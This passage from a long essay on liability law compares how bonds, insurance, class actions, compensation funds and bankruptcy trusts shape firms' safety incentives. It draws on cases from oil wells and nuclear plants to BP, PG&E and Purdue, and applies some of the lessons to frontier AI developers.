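Producers are supposed to plug a well with cement when they finish with it, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Departing firms abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the bond requirement and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, shows that this drop occurred among small drillers and not large ones, so an industry-wide cause is unlikely to explain it.

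Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 per cent, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. This result deserves much less weight, because he could not reliably match every blowout to a company and so used statewide totals. The margin of error in the Louisiana comparison is also wide, covering falls of about 5 to 97 per cent. By his rough matching, the smallest producers, who together supplied a fifth of the state's output, had caused about 40 per cent of earlier blowouts, so the total would not have fallen by half even if all of those firms had stopped having them.

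Boomhower's environmental results all compare the years before and after the law, because accidents are too infrequent to compare month by month. Other changes at the same time could therefore have affected the results. He checked the regulator's other rule changes from 2001 and 2002 and found that they were mostly procedural.

The result on abandoned wells is more interesting because the bond covered only 5 or 6 per cent of the estimated harm. Producers could post $2 for each foot of well depth, or $6,600 for an average well, which was also the regulator's estimate of what it cost to plug one. Boomhower puts the harm from an abandoned well at about $120,000, mostly from polluted groundwater, though he warns that this figure rests on strong assumptions.

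The bond was enough to make firms plug their wells because plugging costs little compared with the damage it prevents. In the accident model, the share of the damage that must be recoverable from a firm to make it plug its wells is also 5 or 6 per cent. This gives some support to Kaye and Cuéllar's assumption that the remaining liability would keep companies careful. But the same bond would do little to induce expensive precautions, because a blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars and the largest bond the law required was $250,000. This is another reason to doubt that the bonds cut blowouts by more than half.

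Recent work suggests that producers can still avoid much of the cost of plugging. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) assembled data on hundreds of thousands of sales of American oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. After a sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged.

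A large company may sell an old well because a smaller operator can run it more cheaply, which benefits everyone, or to pass the plugging bill to a buyer that will go bankrupt before paying it. The steady production is consistent with the first explanation, and the lower rate of plugging with the second. Sellers choose which wells to sell, so the difference in plugging may partly reflect differences between the wells. But the study tracks transfers to weaker firms directly, whereas Ringleb and Wiggins could only infer them. A $6,600 bond would also be too small for many wells now, since plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

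### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of data to test whether the way insurers set prices affects leaks from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. Michigan had run a public fund that paid to clean up leaks and charged all owners the same, however likely their tanks were to leak. When the fund closed to new claims in the 1990s, owners had to find private insurance, which cost more for old and badly built tanks. Neighbouring states kept their public funds.

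Yin and colleagues estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, mainly because owners closed or replaced risky tanks before they leaked. This fits the theory that insurance makes firms more careful when insurers can check their precautions, and insurers can easily check a tank's age and construction. Only one state made the switch, which weakens the evidence. Owners with generous public cover may also be readier to report leaks, so part of the fall could be due to owners reporting fewer of them.

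### Damages caps and safety

Studies of caps on damages conflict. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared accidental death rates across the states from 1981 to 2000, excluding motor accidents. They found fewer deaths after states capped damages for pain and suffering, made punitive damages harder to prove, or limited product liability. They estimated that the period's tort reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

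Rubin and Shepherd explain their result by arguing that lower liability reduces the price of things that save lives, such as medicines, safety equipment and medical care, so people buy more of them. They also suggest that people are more careful when they expect less compensation. Their study is the best statistical evidence that too much liability can make people less safe, and it supports the subsidy argument for limiting liability.

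But the study did not trace the deaths to particular products or prices. Many accidental deaths, such as falls at home, involve nobody who could be sued, and states that passed reforms may have differed in other ways that affected safety. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the rise in accidental deaths when states let defendants deduct what a victim's own insurance had paid, because that reform reduces liability too.

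Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found the opposite effect in hospitals. They compared five states that began capping malpractice damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. They measured safety using hospital records of complications that good care can often prevent, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. Safety gradually declined in the states with new caps, relative to the others. A gradual decline is plausible, since hospitals would take time to change their habits, but it also makes other causes harder to rule out. Five states are a small sample, and hospitals may record complications differently.

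Both findings could be right. Suppose a cap raises the chance that a hospital harms a patient from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, but also makes treatment cheap enough for more people to get it. Zabinski and Black would record a decline in safety because they measured complications among treated patients, while Rubin and Shepherd might record fewer deaths because they measured deaths in the whole population. In economic terms, the cap would have lowered the care level and raised the level of an activity that saves lives.

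Rubin and Shepherd's argument is weaker when the victims are not customers, because a lower price mainly helps people who buy the product. A family whose well water is polluted gains very little from slightly cheaper oil. The studies of toxic waste, abandoned wells and leaking tanks deal mostly with harm to non-customers, and firms in them generally took more care when they bore more of the cost.

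### From frequent accidents to rare disasters

These studies cover familiar industries with thousands of sites and many fairly small accidents. They show that firms respond to liability, but the size of the response depends on how much liability changed and what the missing precautions cost. Nobody can apply the 5 to 9 per cent from the Bestfoods study, or the much larger fall in abandoned wells, to a blackout or an AI catastrophe.

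Researchers also could not run the same kind of study on rare disasters. If five frontier AI developers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and a no-duty rule doubled that chance, together they would cause one catastrophe every ten years on average instead of one every twenty. Researchers would need about two centuries of records to distinguish the two rates reliably. They would have to measure precautions instead, as Akey and Appel did when they counted changes to equipment and processes.

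The biggest producers in Texas hardly reacted to the bonds, but an abandoned well is a small liability for a large oil company, which could pay for it anyway. Their response therefore doesn't show that large companies need no extra incentive when the possible losses are much larger. A catastrophe could cost more than even a very rich AI developer owns, which would put the developer in much the same position as a small driller with a leaking well.

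Insurance may also work less well for AI than it did in Texas and Michigan. An insurer can look up how many wells a driller owns or how old a tank is, but has no equally simple way to check whether an AI model is safe. Trout is more hopeful. He argues from economic theory and past cases in other industries that insurers can do the most good where accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those accidents. He thinks governments would have to require the right kind of cover.

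## Grouping claims and paying from funds instead of denying duty

Most of these studies suggest that firms take less care when they escape liability. If so, a court gives up some safety when it refuses claims because there are too many. It may be better for a judge to hear many claims together, or for a legislature to create a compensation fund, which pays victims under fixed rules outside ordinary lawsuits. Both approaches can make each claim much cheaper to handle, but some versions remove almost as much of the injurer's incentive to take care as a no-duty rule does.

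### Hearing many claims at once

In a class action, a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and the result binds the whole group. In most federal class actions for damages, the questions class members share must outweigh their individual ones, and members may opt out and sue alone. The federal rule's drafters advised in 1966 that a mass accident was usually unsuitable for a class action, since each victim's case would raise its own questions.

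Multidistrict consolidation keeps the lawsuits separate but sends them to one federal judge for discovery and other pretrial work. Any that haven't settled then go back to their original courts. The judge can also arrange test trials, in which juries decide a few typical cases. The verdicts don't bind the other claimants, but both sides can use them to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. State courts, which would hear most suits over a blackout, have similar procedures.

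A more radical method is to average the awards. In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries*, a federal judge in Texas was handling 2,298 asbestos claims. Juries decided 160 of them, and he planned to give each remaining claimant the average award for people with the same disease. An appeals court rejected the plan in 1998, holding that a jury had to decide whether asbestos had injured each claimant and how badly.

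Paying every claimant the same average sum would remove much of the economic case for refusing small claims. In the earlier example of a million people who each lost $300, allowing the claims had a net cost of $0.6 million a year, because proving each person's loss cost another $300. If a court paid everyone the average and spent only $10 a person checking that they qualified, allowing the claims would produce a net gain of $2.3 million. An average is unfair to someone whose loss was unusually large. But the firm's incentive to take care depends on the total it pays, so overpayments and underpayments that cancel out do not weaken it.

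### Rosenberg's case for compulsory grouping

David Rosenberg, a law professor at Harvard, thinks courts should group all the claims from a mass accident whether or not the claimants agree. Rosenberg (2000) argues in *Mass Tort Class Actions* that defendants already have a class action in practice, because they prepare their answer to the common questions once and use it in every case. Claimants can spread their costs in the same way only if they join together.

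Rosenberg and Scanlon (2005), in *Class Actions*, give the example of an insurance company whose sales practices cost 2,500 customers $100,000 each. With $250 million at stake, the company spends $10 million defending itself on the questions common to all the claims, which is only $4,000 per claim. No customer with $100,000 at stake would spend close to $10 million on the same questions. Joining in groups of 250 would not solve the problem, because if the company raised its spending to $25 million, each member would have to contribute $100,000 to match it, which is the whole value of the claim.

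This imbalance can reduce the recoverable share. Suppose victims of the $5 billion disaster have valid claims under strict liability but win only 40 per cent of them because the firm outspends the victims. The firm will then buy precaution A but not precaution B. If grouping the claims raised the figure to 80 per cent, the firm would buy both.

Rosenberg and Scanlon doubt that claimants will group themselves voluntarily. Finding all the claimants is expensive, and lawyers can wait for somebody else to develop the evidence and copy it. People with strong claims also have a reason to leave the group. They would therefore have the court group all actual and potential claims as soon as the first injured person sued, with no right to opt out. The court would set the total damages first, then divide the money according to how badly each person was hurt, not how strong each legal claim was. Rosenberg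 and Scanlon argue that people who did not yet know whether they would be victims would choose this system because it prevents more accidents.

The argument is more convincing about the direction of the bias than about its size. Rosenberg and Scanlon acknowledge that claimants' lawyers already collect large numbers of cases and share costs. The critic Howard Erichson suggests that a lawyer with enough valuable cases may have sufficient reason to pursue them vigorously. Rosenberg and Scanlon reply that the lawyer will still invest too little, but they accept that the extent of the problem is an empirical question. *Mass Torts and Due Process* (Campos 2012) also treats unequal stakes as a reason for class actions.

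New York's courts gave blackout victims some of the benefits of grouping by holding Con Edison, in their cases, to the gross negligence verdict the grocery chain had won. But this gave the two sides unequal stakes in the chain's case, because the chain was suing over about $40,000 while Con Edison risked losing on gross negligence in every later case. The chain won even though it had less at stake.

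### What grouping costs

A claimant in a compulsory class cannot choose a lawyer, refuse a settlement or insist on a trial. That matters much more to somebody with a broken back than to a household whose frozen food spoiled. The class's lawyers may put their own fees ahead of the claimants' interests. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on litigation, points out that judges have little means of checking a settlement that both sides want approved. A settlement that pays the lawyers well but costs the firm little would also weaken the firm's incentive to take care.

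Defendants have the opposite worry, that a class can force them to settle weak claims. If a class has a 5 per cent chance of winning $1 billion, the expected cost is $50 million, but managers who fear for the company might pay $100 million to avoid the trial. If 1,000 people sued separately for $1 million each, with the same chance of success, the company would lose about 50 cases and pay about $50 million, and it would face little risk of ruin. Judge Richard Posner relied on this worry in 1995 when he broke up a class of haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 trials. Holding several test trials and averaging the results would reduce the gamble while keeping the claims together.

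The Supreme Court limited grouping in two asbestos cases. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), it rejected a settlement covering hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, who had been exposed to asbestos in different jobs and at different times. Those already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while those still healthy needed money set aside for the future. The Court held that the same representatives could not bargain for both groups.

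In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), an asbestos manufacturer and its insurers had agreed on a $1.5 billion fund and wanted to stop claimants from opting out, arguing that there was too little money for everyone. Fibreboard was worth about $235 million but would have contributed only $500,000 of its own. The Court required independent evidence that the money was limited and would not accept the figure the parties had negotiated. Asbestos companies increasingly turned to bankruptcy trusts instead.

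These rulings would be less of an obstacle after a blackout, which has one cause and injures people at once. The Supreme Court said in *Amchem* that a single disaster might suit a class action, and a judge could group the claims only to decide gross negligence, leaving each person's injuries for later. *Strauss* was also less demanding than *Ortiz*, where the Court required proof of a shortage of money before claimants could lose their right to sue alone. In *Strauss*, Kaye rejected the whole claim without asking what Con Edison could pay.

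### Four ways to finance a fund

A fund can avoid most of the work of a trial, but its effect on safety depends largely on who puts money into it.

| Scheme | Who pays | Does the payment rise with risk? | What victims give up | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Reactor owners | Partly, through insurance premiums | Damages above a limit, unless Congress pays them | Insurers and courts handle claims |
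| BP's claims facility | BP | Yes, because BP paid for its own spill | Further claims against BP, if they took a final payment | BP at first paid the administrator's firm $850,000 a month, besides other contractors |
| Childhood vaccines | Buyers, through a tax on each dose | No | The right to sue first, and claims over a vaccine's design | The fund also pays claimants' lawyers, often even when they lose |
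| September 11 | Taxpayers | No | The right to sue the airlines | Under 2 per cent of the money paid |

### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, electric companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants without protection against the cost of a disaster. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability but guarantees some money for victims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry the largest liability policy available, now $500 million. If an accident does more damage, the owners of the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 per cent surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the limit for one accident is about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. After a severe release of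 radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences.

The scheme paid quickly in its largest test. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had to leave, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and litigation eventually cost about $71 million, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. After a much larger accident, payments could be slow from the start, because an owner has to contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

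The scheme gives an individual owner much less reason to be careful than its $16.3 billion limit suggests. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If an accident at one American reactor did that much damage, the industry would pay for about 18 per cent of it. An owner with a single reactor would pay $166 million, or less than 0.2 per cent of the damage, because its competitors would pay the rest of the shared layer. Under the accident model, an owner who would pay so little has reason to take only the cheapest precautions.

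Other pressures fill part of the gap. The owner would lose its plant in a serious accident. Its competitors have reason to watch it, since its carelessness could cost them $166 million per reactor. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body. Insurers also inspect plants, and Trout reports that they add surcharges based on an engineering rating of each site. These ratings broadly agree with those of the regulator and the industry body. He also cites a 1981 study that found premiums implied a serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while an official report had estimated one every 20,000. The later record was closer to the insurers' figure. So insurers can price a rare technological accident reasonably well, although their policies cover only the first $500 million.

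### How large the nuclear subsidy is

Estimates of what the liability limit is worth to the nuclear industry vary widely. Anthony Heyes, an economist writing in the magazine Regulation in 2002, knew of only two formal estimates. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had put the value at up to $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that work and reduced the figure to about a tenth. Both estimates inferred the cost of insuring a catastrophe from the premiums for much smaller losses, which assumes that insurers know how likely a catastrophe is. Heyes called both, including his own, "at best, unreliable".

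The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 study, used engineering estimates to arrive at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant. The calculation is hard to follow because the office describes a $500 billion accident that would happen three times in 100 million years, which has an expected cost of only $15,000 a year. Either other accidents account for nearly all of the $600,000, or one of the figures is wrong.

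The size of the subsidy matters for safety as well as for the price of electricity. If the expected harm above the limit is $600,000 a year, a precaution against that part of the harm cannot be worth more than $600,000 a year, so the limit barely weakens owners' incentives to take care. If it is $33 million a year, owners might leave out some very valuable precautions, and the public would depend on the regulator to require them.

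### BP's claims facility

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 holds companies liable for their oil spills without proof of fault. They must compensate people who lose profits because a spill damaged natural resources, even if those people don't own the resources. Congress thus largely abandoned, for oil spills, the rule that Breyer had applied in the Boston Harbor case. A tax on each barrel of oil finances a public fund, which can pay victims when the responsible company doesn't and then seek repayment from the company.

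In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a spill that lasted months. The Oil Pollution Act capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, apart from clean-up costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP agreed not to rely on the cap. After negotiations with the government, it promised $20 billion for a trust and let Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer, run a separate claims office.

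BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012), an audit for the Justice Department, found that the facility processed more than a million claims in a year and a half. It paid over $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses, including $840 million in its second full month. Judges predict this kind of flood of claims when they refuse a duty, but the facility dealt with most of it faster than many courts decide a single case.

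It did so partly by denying about 60 per cent of claimants, mostly because their type of business did not qualify or because they had not documented a loss from the spill. In the first phase it asked for fewer documents from people whose location and industry made a loss likely. Cuéllar thought a court could not draw such lines fairly for the Porter Ranch gas leak. Feinberg drew similar lines for the spill, but people whose claims were denied could still apply to the public fund or sue.

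The auditors found errors that had harmed almost 7,300 claimants, who were due another $64 million, or about 1 per cent of what the office had paid. They also found more than 2,600 people whom the office had wrongly turned down but whose files did not show whether they had lost money.

The more serious worry is what claimants gave up. Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Fund Pays $43 Million in ‘Quick Pay’ Claims* (2010) reported that in December 2010 Feinberg offered individuals $5,000 and businesses $25,000 to drop any further claims against BP. Several states' attorneys general urged caution because nobody knew what the later damage would be. If many people settle for less than they lost, the injurer doesn't pay for all the harm it did.

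BP nevertheless kept paying. A court-supervised settlement replaced Feinberg's office in 2012 and had paid another $1 billion on new claims by January 2013, according to Claims Journal (2013). BP then settled with the federal government and five states for more than $20 billion, according to the Department of the Interior's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* (2015). By 2018 the company put its total costs at about $65 billion and was still in business.

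This is good evidence that a very large company can survive very many claims. But the claims office alone paid out more than 80 times the $75 million cap, which a driller with $2 billion could not have done, so the incentive came from BP's wealth and its decision not to use the cap. Full payment may also have exceeded the loss to society, since BDO Consulting found that lost earnings and profits accounted for 97 per cent of the money paid, and some of the lost trade probably went to businesses elsewhere.

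### Vaccines and September 11

Congress created the vaccine programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. An injured person applies to a special court office and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion to about 12,000 people. Congress set a 240-day target for decisions, but many claims have taken years.

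A tax on each dose finances the programme. At first the tax reflected each vaccine's risk: $4.56 for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 29 cents for polio. Since 1997 it has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. Neither version charged a careless manufacturer more than a careful one making the same vaccine, so safety depends mainly on regulators and on the lawsuits that remain possible. Vaccines are still a strong case for limiting liability, because vaccination also protects people who are not vaccinated. Congress encouraged vaccine production while compensating injured children, whereas a no-duty rule would have left them to bear the cost.

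The original September 11 fund had no connection with risk. Between 2001 and 2004, Feinberg distributed about $7 billion of taxpayers' money to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. About 97 per cent of the eligible families of the dead took part. In return, they gave up the right to sue the airlines, whose liability Congress had also limited to their insurance coverage. The fund was quick and generous, but a company that expects the government to pay after the next disaster has less reason to prevent it. Trout calls this "charity hazard".

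### Automatic payments for long outages

New York has since passed a law that requires utilities to compensate customers, without a lawsuit, when a storm outage lasts 72 hours or more. Households get a $25 credit for each further day without power and limited sums for spoiled food and medicine. *An Amendment to the Public Service Law Requires Utility Companies to Compensate* (Freeman, 2025) summarises a June 2025 ruling by a state appeals court that utilities may not recover the cost from ratepayers.

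If 300,000 households lost power for five days, and each received $50 in credits and $235 for food, the utility would owe about $86 million. Fixed payments are cheap to process, so they suit numerous small losses, which are the hardest to justify taking to court. The ban on charging ratepayers also corrects a weakness in Judge Meyer's proposal for paying the *Strauss* judgments. If Con Edison could raise its rates to cover damages, it would survive, but its customers would pay for its carelessness and its shareholders would have little reason to object.

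The law would not have helped Julius Strauss, because the 1977 blackout was too short to qualify and any payment for spoiled food would have been small compared with the harm from his fall. The threshold also gives a utility an odd incentive to restore power to households that have waited 71 hours before those that have waited 80, since the larger payments for food begin at 72 hours.

### Which funds keep firms careful

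Suppose ten firms each risk causing the $5 billion disaster in the accident model, and a fund compensates every victim in full. Precautions A and B still cost $10 million and $30 million a year.

| Who finances the fund | Firm's yearly saving from A | Further saving from B | Precautions it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | None | None | None |
| All ten firms equally | $5 million | $4 million | None |
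| The firm that caused the disaster, if it has $2 billion | $20 million | $16 million | A |
| Each firm, by a yearly charge equal to its own expected harm | $50 million | $40 million | A and B |

Victims are compensated equally in every row, provided taxpayers cover what the $2 billion firm cannot pay. A taxpayer-financed fund compensates people without deterring anyone. Charging every firm the same amount adds little deterrence, although it may discourage firms from entering a dangerous business. Michigan's experience with fuel tanks supports this, since leaks fell after private insurers replaced a public fund that had charged every owner the same.

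A charge based on risk can do more than a lawsuit when a firm could not pay for a disaster, because the firm pays the charge beforehand. But, like compulsory insurance, it makes firms careful only if somebody can measure each firm's risk, and measuring it would be the main difficulty for a public insurer of AI. Trout thinks a government backstop could work like a tax on risk if it were designed well, but would create severe moral hazard if it were designed badly.

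Where risk is hard to measure, a fund is safer if it pays victims promptly and then recovers the money from the firm that caused the harm, as the oil-spill fund can. Taxpayers or the rest of the industry would cover only what that firm could not pay.

A judge can order test trials or approve a class action but cannot levy a tax on risk. But a judge's ruling on duty affects whether a company will agree to a fund. BP negotiated its $20 billion fund while facing strict liability to fishermen and hotel owners who had never dealt with it. After the 2003 blackout, Con Edison owed the New Jersey clammers no duty, so it had no such reason to offer them anything.

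## Bankruptcy trusts as rationing after the harm

BP could afford its fund, but a company that cannot pay everyone it has injured can file for bankruptcy, where a court divides its assets among the people it owes. Bankruptcy rations compensation after the harm, when the court can count the claims and value the company, whereas a no-duty rule rations it beforehand, whether or not the defendant could pay.

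### How a company reorganises

American companies that want to stay in business file under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. A case over mass injuries usually goes through five steps:

1. The company files a petition, which automatically halts the lawsuits against it. Its victims become creditors, alongside its banks and suppliers.
2. A judge may estimate what all the claims are worth, because trying each one would take too long. The two sides often agree on a figure before the judge reaches one.
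3. Committees of creditors negotiate a plan with the company, and each class of creditors votes on it. Normally a class accepts if more than half of those voting agree and they hold at least two-thirds of the money owed. The result binds those who voted against.
4. If the court confirms the plan, the company gives cash, insurance rights and often shares to a bankruptcy trust, a fund that pays present and future injury claims in the company's place.
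5. The trust values each claim, usually from a schedule of injuries, and pays a fixed fraction of that value, known as the payment percentage.

Suppose a trust has $100 million and expects 4,000 claims worth $100,000 each. It can pay 25 per cent of each claim, or $25,000 a person. After it has paid 2,000 people, the trustees learn that another 6,000 will claim, not the 2,000 they expected. The remaining $50 million must now cover $600 million of claims, so the trust can pay only about 8 per cent of each. People who fell ill early receive three times as much as people who develop the same illness later.

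### The Manville trust and section 524(g)

The first asbestos trust came out of the bankruptcy of Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, which filed in 1982. According to the RAND report *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (Dixon, McGovern and Coombe, 2010), the trust began with assets worth about $2.5 billion. Its planners expected at most 100,000 claims, and at one point expected them to average about $25,000, which would have used up the money exactly. The trust therefore paid claims in full, first come, first served. By 1992 more than 190,000 people had claimed and the trust was insolvent. It resumed payments in 1995 at 10 per cent of each claim's value, with priority for the most seriously ill. By September 2009 it had received 817,264 claims.

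The forecast of asbestos claims was too low by a factor of eight, which gives judges who worry about floods of claims a real example. But blackout injuries are easier to count early than asbestos illnesses, and law firms found many of the asbestos claimants through mass screenings of workers.

In 1994 Congress wrote Manville's revised arrangement into section 524(g) of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*. Under this section, a court can send all present and future asbestos claims to a trust and permanently bar people from suing the company over them. The main conditions are:

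- the company is likely to face substantial future claims whose number, size and timing nobody can determine
- at least 75 per cent of the claimants who vote accept the plan
- the trust owns a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a bankrupt subsidiary, or would be entitled to them if specified events occurred
- the court appoints a representative for people who may claim later
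- the trust can be expected to treat similar present and future claims in much the same way

The order can also protect owners, managers and insurers who have not filed for bankruptcy. As *The Mass Tort Claimants Bargain* (2024) notes, this is the only section of the code written expressly for mass injury claims, and it covers only asbestos.

### What asbestos victims received

By 2011 about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, according to *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Sixty trusts had started with about $37 billion in total. Through 2010 they paid at least $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, though one person could claim from several trusts.

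The payment percentages ranged from 1.1 to 100, with a median of 25. For mesothelioma, a cancer that typically kills within a year or two of diagnosis, the median scheduled value in RAND's survey was $126,000, but the payment percentages reduced the median to $27,000. A victim might also collect similar sums from other trusts and sue companies that were still solvent.

Victims received a larger share of each dollar spent through trusts than through lawsuits. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* estimated that by 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims and asbestos litigation had cost more than $70 billion. The table compares where each dollar went. The figures for trusts assume that claimants' lawyers took a quarter of each payment, which people familiar with the trusts described as typical.

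| Share of each dollar spent | Lawsuits, to 2002 | Largest trusts, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims, after their lawyers' fees | 42 cents | About 71 cents |
| Victims' lawyers and related costs | 27 cents | About 24 cents |
| Defence costs, or running the trust | 31 cents | About 5 cents |

If we leave aside the cost of precautions and the value of compensation, claims that cost as much to handle as asbestos lawsuits would have to prevent 58 per cent of the harm to be worth allowing. At the trusts' costs, they would have to prevent only 29 per cent.

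However, the comparison makes the trusts look better than they are, because it omits the cost of negotiating each bankruptcy and uses figures from 2008, an unusually busy year. In 2006, claimants and their lawyers together received only 71 to 75 cents of each dollar the trusts spent. Trusts also depend on earlier lawsuits, because they base their payment schedules on the company's past settlements, which would not have existed if courts had refused asbestos claims from the start.

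### Future victims, shareholders and workers

People who will fall ill later have no vote on the plan. Their representative must consent to major changes in how the trust operates, but so must a committee of lawyers for current claimants. RAND found that one law firm was represented at 15 of the 26 largest trusts. Brown, in the Buffalo Law Review, argues that current claimants' influence leads to lax standards and inflated payments, which leave too little for later claimants. By the time of that article, the median payment had fallen to 14 per cent, and the trusts had about $18 billion left for the next four decades. A solvent company can sometimes make up the difference, but RAND's *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011) notes that some people were exposed only to bankrupt companies' asbestos and depend entirely on the trusts.

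Shareholders can lose most or all of the company, which should make managers more careful, but the threat is weak when an illness takes forty years to appear. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar of damages due in forty years costs a company only 14 cents today, and the managers who skimped on ventilation will have retired long before then. The delay would weaken the incentive to take care even if the company could pay in full.

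Asbestos bankruptcies also hurt the companies' workers. A study published by the Institute for Legal Reform (2003) estimated that the average worker with a retirement account at a bankrupt asbestos company lost about $8,300, a quarter of the account. It put the direct costs of the bankruptcies, such as lawyers' and accountants' fees, at $325 million to $650 million. The institute campaigns against liability, but these losses are real, and defenders of no-duty rules can fairly cite them.

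### PG&E's fires

PG&E supplies electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started a series of wildfires, including the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people. California makes a utility pay for property its equipment burns, even if the utility was not careless and the owner is not a customer. PG&E therefore faced the kind of liability to non-customers that the court in *Strauss* spared Con Edison.

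PG&E kept operating and left bankruptcy in July 2020. It had agreed to provide $13.5 billion for victims before a federal judge could finish estimating their claims. PG&E said that law firms representing about 70 per cent of the more than 70,000 victims supported the deal. Half of the victims' money was in PG&E shares. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that separate settlements with insurers and local governments were entirely in cash and brought the total above $25 billion.

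The victims waited years for their money. The Fire Victim Trust began paying a standard share of each approved claim in March 2021, starting at 30 per cent (Insurance Journal, 2021). By that June it had paid only $436 million, or 3.2 per cent of the promised sum (United Policyholders, *After years of deadly fires PG&E again vows to do better*). It raised the share to 45 per cent in February 2022 (Fire Victim Trust, *Increased Pro Rata Payment Percentage*) and to 70 per cent in October 2024. The trust says a final payment due on October 14, 2026, nearly eight years after the Camp Fire, will bring the total to 71.25 per cent.

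Paying victims in PG&E shares made them investors in the company that had burned their homes, so their compensation would shrink if PG&E caused another disaster. The share price recovered and the trust raised more than $14 billion, but it had approved $19.2 billion of claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments to PG&E wildfire claimants*.

Shareholders also lost heavily, as the shares fell from about $70 before the fires of October 2017 to about $10 in mid-2021. PG&E replaced its chief executive and most of its board. It pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, and began setting lines in dangerous areas to shut off within a tenth of a second of a fault.

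Nobody can say how much of this the damages caused. Prosecutors, regulators and a federal judge supervising PG&E's probation for an earlier gas explosion were also pressing for change, and customers are paying for much of the safety work. But bankruptcy did not end the company's liability for new fires. PG&E's accounts show that by the end of 2025 it had paid $3.3 billion in connection with three fires between 2019 and 2022.

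Defenders of limited liability can also draw on this case. California's legislature did not think bankruptcy was a good enough way to handle the next big fire, so in 2019 it created a $21 billion fund to help utilities pay wildfire claims, funded equally by the utilities and their customers.

### Purdue's owners

Shareholders usually have only their investment at risk, and they can reduce that risk by taking money out before the victims sue. The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the addictive painkiller OxyContin. Between 2008 and 2016, members of the family withdrew about $11 billion from the company, or roughly three-quarters of its assets. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

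Creditors filed claims totalling more than $40 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year and a poor measure of what they could have proved. According to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, the first plan might have paid someone with a potentially deadly addiction as little as $3,500. The Sacklers offered to contribute up to $6 billion in return for an order ending opioid claims against them, including claims by people who had not consented.

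In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the bankruptcy code did not allow this. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy or made all their assets available to creditors. The underlying reason, according to an outline from the American College of Bankruptcy, is that a victim's direct claim against an owner belongs to the victim, so the bankrupt company cannot settle it. Congress made an exception for asbestos, but the Court would not extend it to opioids.

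After the ruling, the Sacklers agreed in January 2025 to pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years, with another $900 million from Purdue. The dissenters had feared that the family would instead withdraw its offer and leave victims with nothing. A judge approved the new bankruptcy plan in November 2025. It protects the family only from the claims of creditors who consent, and sets aside about $850 million for individual victims, while most of the rest goes to state and local governments. The ruling therefore delayed payment by more than a year but did not prevent a settlement. It also made it harder for owners to use a company's bankruptcy to limit their own liability.

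### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

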